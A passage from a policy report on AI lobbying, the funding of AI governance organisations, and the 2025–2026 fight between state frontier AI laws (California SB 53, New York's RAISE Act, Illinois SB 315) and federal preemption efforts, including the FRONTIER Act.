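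Spending is also a poor predictor of success. Issue One writes that the industry's spending "paid off", and Nvidia did win several decisions in the year its lobbying spending rose nearly eightfold. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, cut its spending by about a fifth in 2025 and still got what it needed most when Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing a law that would have banned the app.

### One filing

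Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025, *Lobbying Report* (2025), shows how little a company's total lobbying spending reveals about its lobbying on AI. The filing covers ten areas, including taxes, trade, immigration, renewable energy and undersea cables. AI appears mainly in one of them, as "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" in a long list that also includes online advertising, child safety, encryption and the rules for payment systems.

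The filing lists 11 bills under the same area. They include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report dangers at AI companies, and the RISE Act, which would give developers some protection from lawsuits. Thirteen lobbyists worked on this area and contacted both chambers of Congress and 11 departments and offices. The filing does not give Meta's position on any of the bills.

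Another bill on the list is H.R. 1, the large tax and spending bill that for a time contained the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The bill also restored a tax break for research costs that was worth billions of dollars to companies like Meta, so Meta would have lobbied on it even without the freeze. Meta may have lobbied for the freeze too, but the listing doesn't show that it did.

Meta spent $5.96 million on lobbying that quarter, according to Quiver Quantitative, a company that compiles public filings, though Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) puts the figure at $5.8 million. An equal split between the ten areas would put about $600,000 on the area that includes AI, but there is no reason to think Meta split the money equally, so any estimate of what it spent on AI, let alone on one AI bill, is a guess.

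Small filings also do not show how much of the lobbying concerned AI. *Feeling the Elephant*, by the blogger cainhillier, describes a report from late 2024 showing that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000. The firm listed AI alongside cloud computing, privacy, government surveillance, antitrust and patents. Outsiders can look up the three lobbyists' careers, but cannot tell whether AI took up most of their meetings or only a few minutes of one.

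Lobbying filings omit some of what companies spend to influence AI policy. Bloomberg Government found that the lobbying firm Forbes Tate advises a defence company on how to present its views on AI without being registered to lobby for it, so the fees are not public. The filings also overstate what companies spend on lobbying about AI, because they combine it with lobbying on other issues.

### Who pays for governance organisations

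The resources of governance organisations are even harder to total. Most are charities that do research and training as well as advocacy, and many depend on the same few donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that it gave about $46 million to AI safety work in 2023, much of it for technical research rather than policy.

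The Future of Life Institute has a different benefactor, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave the institute digital tokens then valued at about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, is another large donor to the field.

Several of these donors have ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested, though he later moved his shares into a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and as part of the arrangement Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has worked at Anthropic since 2025.

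By some measures, governance organisations are not poor. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 were about 15 times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025, though the comparison is not fair because most of the grants paid for research and OpenAI's lobbying total excludes its own researchers and publicity. The organisations that deal with legislators are often tiny. Encode, formerly Encode Justice, had three full-time employees in 2025, while Meta hired 89 federal lobbyists that year, 55 of whom worked on AI by Public Citizen's count.

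Donors and companies also pay for staff inside government. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in AI and biosecurity in congressional offices and federal agencies and pays them. Politico reported in October 2023 that some of the fellows worked for legislators who were drafting AI bills. In December it reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

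### Is this network a lobby?

The network's critics include investors who want light regulation and some researchers who study discrimination and surveillance by existing AI systems. They say that it is a lobby and that its donors have bought their own worries a place at the top of the agenda. In their account, a congressional office that needs someone who understands AI gets a free expert from a programme funded by people who think AI might end civilisation. The office then reads reports by think tanks with the same funder and hears testimony from researchers with grants from it. On this view, nobody has to lobby for a particular bill, because everyone the office consults already agrees about which problem matters most.

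In the best-documented example, Politico reported that the think tank RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND researchers helped to shape the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order. Most governance organisations would have called this corporate influence if a company had paid for the same work.

Defenders reply that Horizon does not tell its fellows what to think and that the fellows answer to the offices where they work. Open Philanthropy also published its grants, while companies seldom publish their spending on research. Most of the donors don't sell a product that the rules would affect. US tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Under the rule that many charities use, the limit is at most $1 million a year. Charities that want to lobby more set up a separate organisation, as the Center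 for AI Safety did with its Action Fund.

The critics are right about these organisations' methods. Some lobby in the ordinary legal sense, and the three sponsors of SB 1047 did so openly. An organisation that pays for experts to work in Congress should expect the same questions whether Google or Moskovitz funds it. The claim that the network exists to serve Anthropic is weaker, because the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now, which would stop much of what Anthropic is trying to do. But donors can be sincere and still be wrong, and an office that hears mainly from their grantees may never learn of the mistake.

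### Citations in public comments

Since lobbyists mostly provide information, companies might win by providing more of it than anyone else. The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for a version of this in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over the agency and other participants. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of it in comments on 40 federal proceedings about AI.

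The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed those under two pages, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns. Businesses had written 709 of the remaining 2,664, more than any other group. A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited.

At equal length, comments from civil society organisations contained 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities had 2.4 times as many as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. Civil society groups cited more than businesses in every category of source, including research, law and government documents, while businesses mostly cited websites.

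Companies' comments contained less documented evidence than other comments, the opposite of what would be expected if companies won by submitting more of it. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. They also note that many companies have called for "evidence-based" policy while citing relatively little evidence themselves.

Companies may still have an information advantage despite this result. Citations point to public material, but the most useful information a frontier developer can give an agency is often unpublished, such as how its own tests work or what they cost. Trade associations, which mostly represent companies, cited law and government documents much more often than the companies did, so some companies may leave such citations to them. Citation counts also miss lobbyists' briefings to congressional offices.

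Companies also shape the research that others cite. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to technology businesses. One was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The authors may have held the same views without these ties, but a legislator would want to know about the ties. A nonprofit that cites such an article gains a source but also passes on work by people with a stake in the rules.

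Tran and colleagues go too far when they call the civil society commenters "honest brokers" who widen the range of options before an agency. They did not examine how commenters used their sources, and an advocate can cite many papers that all support the same conclusion. Just 38 commenters made more than half of all citations to their own organisations' work, and 13 of the 38 were civil society groups, while ten were businesses. The study also did not measure any effect on rules, and an agency might read a nonprofit's sources but still follow a company's advice.

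### OpenAI's subpoenas

Some critics of the companies had to spend time defending themselves. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released them from the agreements.

The following year OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and a small watchdog called the Midas Project. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, was trying to block its conversion to a more conventional for-profit company. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, who had moved to Encode after working on SB 1047, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him with one at home during dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB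 53, the California safety bill that Encode was sponsoring. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He said that the brief and the sudden appearance of several groups opposed to the restructuring raised fair questions about who was funding them. He added that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that sheriff's deputies often deliver them. Encode and the Midas Project said that Musk did not fund them.

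Kwon's explanation is reasonable for part of what OpenAI requested. Musk was a competitor with a grievance, and if he had secretly paid for a campaign against the restructuring, OpenAI had a good reason to find out. The explanation is less convincing for the request about SB 53, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate structure and the deputy arrived in August 2025, in the last weeks of the legislature's session. OpenAI's lawyers may simply have followed the usual practice of writing requests broadly, but a three-person organisation would feel the same pressure. Joshua Achiam, a senior employee at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

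Encode did not hand over the documents about the bill or drop its support, and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September. If the subpoenas discouraged other groups from criticising OpenAI, there would be little record of it, because organisations that decide to keep quiet rarely say why in public.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic came under pressure from the White House. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

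Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. Start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, he wrote, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to the company's work for the Pentagon and its praise for much of Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic had also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, which is some evidence against the accusation that it cares only about profit.

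Sacks's charge is a version of Stigler's theory. Anthropic does gain if customers and officials think its products are unusually safe, and complying with SB 53, as with SB 1047, costs it less than it costs a competitor starting from nothing. SB 53's exemption, like the one Altman proposed in 2023, does not protect a newcomer large enough to challenge the leaders. But SB 53 also applies to OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can afford to comply as easily as Anthropic can. A company looking for protection from rivals would want something more like a licensing requirement.

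Sacks had a weaker case when he blamed Anthropic for state regulation in general. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, according to a count that Moore cites. The measures covered subjects as varied as deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, and most had nothing to do with Anthropic. Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Anthropic gave it even qualified support, and SB 53 was his second attempt.

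Sacks also had financial interests. He had sold some large holdings, including shares in Meta and xAI, but Issue One reports that he and his venture capital firm kept more than 400 investments in AI-related companies that stood to benefit from a halt to state regulation. Financial interests, including Anthropic's revenue, don't make Sacks wrong about Anthropic or Amodei wrong about safety.

### Safety claims as a way to weaken oversight

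Sacks thinks companies use talk of safety to get more regulation, while Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can use it to get less. Yew and Judge are interested in how safety and privacy technologies affect the law, as well as whether the technologies work.

They describe two mechanisms. In the first, a company uses a technology to avoid an existing law. Privacy law, for example, applies to personal data. If a company trains its models on synthetic data (artificial records generated to resemble real ones), it can argue that the law no longer covers what it does, even if the data still reveal something about real people. In the second, a company influences rules that officials have yet to write. It develops and publishes its own safety tests, then invites the government to treat them as the standard. Officials who lack tests of their own may then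 settle for voluntary standards that the industry controls.

The second mechanism fits the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments and OpenAI's 2025 proposal for a voluntary federal partnership in place of state safety rules. An official who accepts such an offer gets testing sooner but gives up the power to require it.

But safety work can also make regulation possible. A legislator cannot require tests for dangerous capabilities until someone has invented them, and the EU's code of practice turned voluntary company practices into a way of complying with binding law. Yew and Judge show, mainly by analysing examples, how safety claims can weaken oversight, but they do not show how often this happens or that companies develop the technologies for that purpose. A particular offer is better judged by whether outsiders can check the results and whether the company faces a penalty for failing.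 A developer that offers tests, however good, is trying to weaken oversight if it offers them instead of accepting a law that requires them.

### The effects on organisations

Legal work is the most immediate burden of these disputes. A large company has lawyers on its staff, while a small nonprofit has to hire them or find some who will work for free. Answering even a reasonable subpoena means searching years of messages and arguing about which ones are private. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that after OpenAI's subpoena his organisation had trouble buying insurance against lawsuits over what it publishes. Without insurance, the cost of defending one lawsuit could close a small watchdog even if it won the case.

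The need for access also constrains critics. Groups that test frontier models need the developers' cooperation to see a model before its release or to study it more closely than a customer can, so a group that publishes a harsh report may worry about being invited back. Critics of government may likewise worry about losing access to officials. Anthropic could withstand the hostility of a senior White House adviser, and by early 2026 it was also in a dispute with the military over the use of its models. A think tank that relies mainly on meetings with officials has more to lose. Moore notes that academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists have an edge over impartial policy groups because the lobbyists present their meetings as education for congressional offices.

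Companies also hire people from governance organisations and their funders. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who had written about the danger of AI systems seeking power, joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Karnofsky. Such people may do more good inside a company, and may take their concerns with them. But they stop being independent critics, and colleagues who hope to follow them have a reason to soften their own criticism. Frontier developers pay much more than charities, so people mostly move towards the companies, although several former OpenAI employees have become critics of the company.

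Governance organisations' dependence on a few donors makes these problems worse. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had promised well over $100 million in grants, many of them for work on AI, and left much of that money unpaid when the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 the exchange's administrators went to court for information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Organisations that had relied on FTX mostly turned to Open Philanthropy, which left them even more dependent on a single funder.

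Anthropic's staff may be the next large source of money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and many early employees have also promised to donate shares. Some of that money will probably go to governance organisations and could free them from relying on Coefficient Giving. But a group that depends on donated Anthropic shares would lose income if it persuaded a government to pass a law that hurt Anthropic.

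## 2025 and 2026: state frontier AI laws and the attempts to override them

Governor Newsom of California had just signed SB 53, the first American law to set safety duties for frontier developers, when David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation in October 2025. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and the Federal Trade Commission. By December 2026 none of these attempts had cancelled a state law, and Congress was considering a bill that would apply much of what the states had required nationwide.

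### What California kept and what it dropped

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for advice. In June 2025 they recommended that developers disclose more, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines.

The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. All of these developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

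Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal texts, notes that the state laws generally count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as a death or an injury. A developer whose model weights were stolen might therefore not have to report the theft until someone used them to hurt people. China hawks worry about such theft more than almost anything else a developer could report.

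SB 53 also leaves out the strongest parts of SB 1047. It does not forbid developers from releasing dangerous models, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Wiener's July 2025 text would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators deleted that requirement in early September. Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, when supporting it no longer meant accepting audits. The timing does not show that Anthropic asked for the deletion.

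OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August it asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or an agreement with the federal testing body. The final law does not go that far, but it allows federal incident-reporting rules to replace California's. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI praised that provision and Meta called SB 53 a positive step.

### New York's bill before and after the governor's changes

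In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, whom a super PAC later campaigned against. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

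New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that they would pass later. The agreed text follows SB 53 closely. It defines large developers by revenue, cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

The ban was the most important loss. Under the signed law, a developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it can release a model that the earlier text might have kept off the market. But New York's law is stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53, and must file information about their ownership with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

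### Illinois adds audits

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, and it later became law. It resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require large developers to pay for an independent compliance audit every year, starting in 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers the subject, told the outlet that the two companies had also helped shape New York's law, and that a federal bill modelled on these laws would therefore meet less resistance from industry. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for states agreeing on similar laws that become a national standard before Congress acts.

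The audit requirement suggests that the companies did not simply get the weakest law available. California dropped audits from its bill in 2025, and Illinois adopted them a year later with two of the largest developers taking part in the negotiations. Those companies may have become more willing to accept audits, or they may have agreed to them in exchange for a late starting date.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as signed | Illinois, SB 315 |
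|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | Largely the same | Largely the same |
| Publication | Safety framework, and a report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
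| Ownership filings with the state | None | Required | Required |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million after a first violation | $3 million after a first violation |
| Anthropic | Endorsed the bill | Welcomed the signed version | Took part in negotiations |
| OpenAI | Wanted European or federal commitments to count instead | Welcomed the signed version | Took part in negotiations |

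### The ten-year moratorium

Several of the largest companies preferred that states not legislate at all. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the large tax and spending bill that Trump wanted by July. It would have stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with an exception for laws that make AI easier to deploy. No federal safety duties existed to replace the state laws.

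A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Republicans did not need Democratic votes. But the Senate's rules require each provision of such a bill to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. A state could have avoided the Senate's moratorium by giving up the money, whereas the House version would have overridden state laws directly.

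The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had urged senators to pass the moratorium. Andreessen Horowitz also supported it. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year freeze too blunt and wanted a federal transparency standard.

Cruz and other supporters of overriding state AI laws argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China win the AI race. Conditions were favourable, since Republicans controlled Congress, the president was sympathetic and some of the richest companies in the world supported them.

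Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the provision in May, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to remove it. Child-safety groups warned that it would block laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed licensing for advanced models in 2023, also opposed it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium's effect on her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an undue burden on AI systems, and critics said this condition would undo much of the exemption. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and joined Democrats in proposing to strike the whole provision. The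 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in the early hours of 1 July.

### Reading the vote

The 99 votes to strike the moratorium exaggerate how many senators opposed the idea. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were against it, so four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the remaining supporters expected to lose, and few wanted to be on record voting for an unpopular measure that was about to fail. Even Cruz voted to strike it.

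The vote is still good evidence that the companies could not get this measure through Congress. They got it into the House bill and kept it under consideration for seven weeks, but the opponents included people whom Republican senators could not dismiss as enemies of business. Governance organisations also campaigned against the moratorium, but concern about catastrophic risk probably did not sway the decisive senators. Blackburn said that Congress should not block state laws before it had passed federal protections for children and privacy. She later wrote her own bill for a national AI framework, so she did not oppose federal rules in principle.

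The China argument failed partly because it left those objections unresolved. A senator could believe everything Cruz said about China and still want Tennessee to protect its musicians. A narrower measure aimed at laws like SB 53 would have tested the argument better, but SB 53 had not yet passed.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and warned that China would otherwise catch up easily. House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which had carried earlier AI measures. But that bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and many of the Republicans who had opposed the moratorium objected again. In early December Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said that they would look for another way, and the proposal never became part of the bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State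 Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) counts this as preemption's second failure in Congress.

On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order instructs federal officials but cannot itself cancel a state law, so this one used two indirect methods.

It created an AI Litigation Task Force under the attorney general, whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. The task force can sue, but to win it must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. That would be hard in a case against SB 53, because Congress has passed no law on frontier safety that SB 53 could conflict with.

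The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme that was not needed to build networks. This threat could work without a court ruling, since a state might change its law to keep the money. But Congress created the programme, and a court could decide that the president had no power to attach the condition. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

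### The framework and the Federal Trade Commission

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also asked Congress to protect children, limit increases in electricity costs, respect intellectual property and prevent censorship. These additional requests addressed concerns raised by some of the people who had defeated the moratorium.

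The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In the proposal, the commissioners argued that a state law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the established doctrine of implied preemption, federal law overrides a state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, even if Congress said nothing about preemption.

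The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A final policy statement would set out how the commission interprets its own statute. It would not bind the courts, but companies could cite it when they challenge a state law.

### The draft that became the FRONTIER Act

The attempt that came closest to a durable federal law was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to meet national requirements much like those in SB 53 and undergo an outside audit every six months.

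Critics attacked both the preemption of state laws and the federal rules offered in exchange. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave nothing in return for state protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Her first point was fair, but the draft did offer something in return, since its audits were stricter than anything a state had enacted. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected to the federal rules, saying that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

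Development and use are also hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law that requires a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release. A state might call that a rule about a product offered to the public, while the company might call it a rule about development.

The draft was split into 11 bills, and its frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Section 9 of the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

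This change is good evidence that governance organisations influenced the bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had criticised the June draft, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the authors rewrote the bill after hearing the group's objections. The group then endorsed it. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, also credited the improvement to "substantial engagement and feedback". Trahan had a reason to advertise that she listened, as Wiener did when he credited Anthropic with amendments to SB 1047, but the text did narrow where critics had asked.

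### What the bill would do

The FRONTIER Act's duties would increase with a developer's size. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and disclose incidents. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether its safeguards were adequate.

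The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law in the table gives an official. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill as introduced has some weaknesses. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although models may become dangerous with less computing power as training methods improve. The exclusivity clause would prevent the president and every other federal official from using another law to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower protections would probably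 survive, because they fall outside the three areas in section 9.

The preemption is narrower than in the June draft but has no expiry date. Its effect on existing laws is less clear than it should be, because a judge could read "new" obligations to mean only those that states adopt after the federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the drafters evidently meant it to cover existing laws. If it did, Illinois would lose its yearly audits, but its residents would gain a stricter federal system, provided federal officials enforced it. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue over many violations.

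The bill had six sponsors, three from each party, when it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has no legal force unless it is enacted.

### Trahan's turn towards a floor

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a different version. It calls for floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal law but keep those that protect people more. It would also set up an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues note that, according to Politico, the new version would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

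Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. The election explains the timing better than lobbying does, because Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much to get a bill through the House. Companies had accepted federal duties partly because they hoped to avoid stricter state ones, and the floor would remove much of that benefit.

### One standard or many

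A developer trains a frontier model once and offers the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, though people elsewhere cannot vote for that state's legislators. This and the federal expertise on weapons that OpenAI had cited against SB 1047 are the best reasons to give Congress the main role. Both apply even to someone who wants strict rules.

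Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, made a more practical argument at a December debate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he warned that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the data they can keep to do so. He said small businesses would suffer most, and some might withdraw from the states with the most difficult rules.

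Other supporters of preemption stress urgency. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried in May 2026 that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, another group that favours light regulation, pointed out that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026)).

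CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the result depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which only 131 became law.

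The practical argument is weakest for frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same documents, and a developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within 24 hours when lives are at risk and within 72 hours otherwise. Small businesses are exempt from most of the duties. Schruers's examples come from other areas, such as child safety, that the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states anyway.

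Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said in the same debate that states had acted because Congress had not. He would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but keep state control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He also thought the June draft's three years of preemption was too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act does not contain that limit. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If it did, most of the reasons for keeping separate state laws would disappear without a broad ban on them.

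A federal floor lets states go beyond whatever protections Congress can agree on, but it can be hard to tell which state laws meet it. Suppose the federal law required incident reports within 15 days and an audit every six months. New York requires reports within 72 hours but no audits. If a court compared the two laws as a whole, it might find New York's weaker and rule that its 72-hour deadline no longer applied. If it compared them clause by clause, the deadline would survive, and companies would still face different rules in different states. Trahan's proposal is still an outline, with no bill text to settle which comparison courts would use.

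### Did the threat change what states did?

The House's approval of the ten-year moratorium did not deter New York's legislators, who passed the RAISE Act three weeks later. There is more reason to suspect that federal pressure influenced Hochul's changes, because she signed the weakened bill about a week after Trump's executive order. She knew the order was coming, since a draft had leaked in November.

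But the order does not explain her changes well. If she had feared a lawsuit or the loss of broadband money, a veto would have been safer, since the signed law still regulates frontier developers. She also had other reasons to weaken the law: companies had lobbied her for months, and adopting California's approach let her present the two laws as a shared standard. The threat of preemption may have made that approach more attractive, because similar state laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork. Her drafts and meetings are not public, but on the available evidence, California's example and the companies' lobbying probably mattered more than the threat.

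Colorado is a more plausible case of federal pressure, though its law was not about frontier AI. The 2024 act aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump criticised it by name in his executive order, and xAI and the Justice Department then sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

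Polis had wanted changes long before the lawsuits. He signed the original act with stated reservations, and a month later he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to revise it. In August 2025 legislators postponed the act until 30 June 2026, so they had to pass a new bill in the spring session if they wanted to replace it before it took effect. The lawsuits strengthened opponents' bargaining position and may have affected how much the legislators cut, but the legislators would probably have changed the act anyway.

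Utah may be the best example of federal pressure, although the pressure there included a direct request as well as the threat of preemption. Axios reported in February 2026 that the White House had told the state's Senate leaders it opposed Fiefia's bill, which would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He withdrew it and plans to try again. Republicans control Utah's legislature, so opposition from a Republican White House could influence legislators more than the prospect of a lawsuit that might fail.

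The threat did not stop other states from passing stricter laws. Illinois added audits five months after the executive order. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May, although CCIA had asked for a veto. The federal campaign may have encouraged some states to hurry, since a state with a law already in force has more to defend when Congress negotiates.

### The position in December 2026

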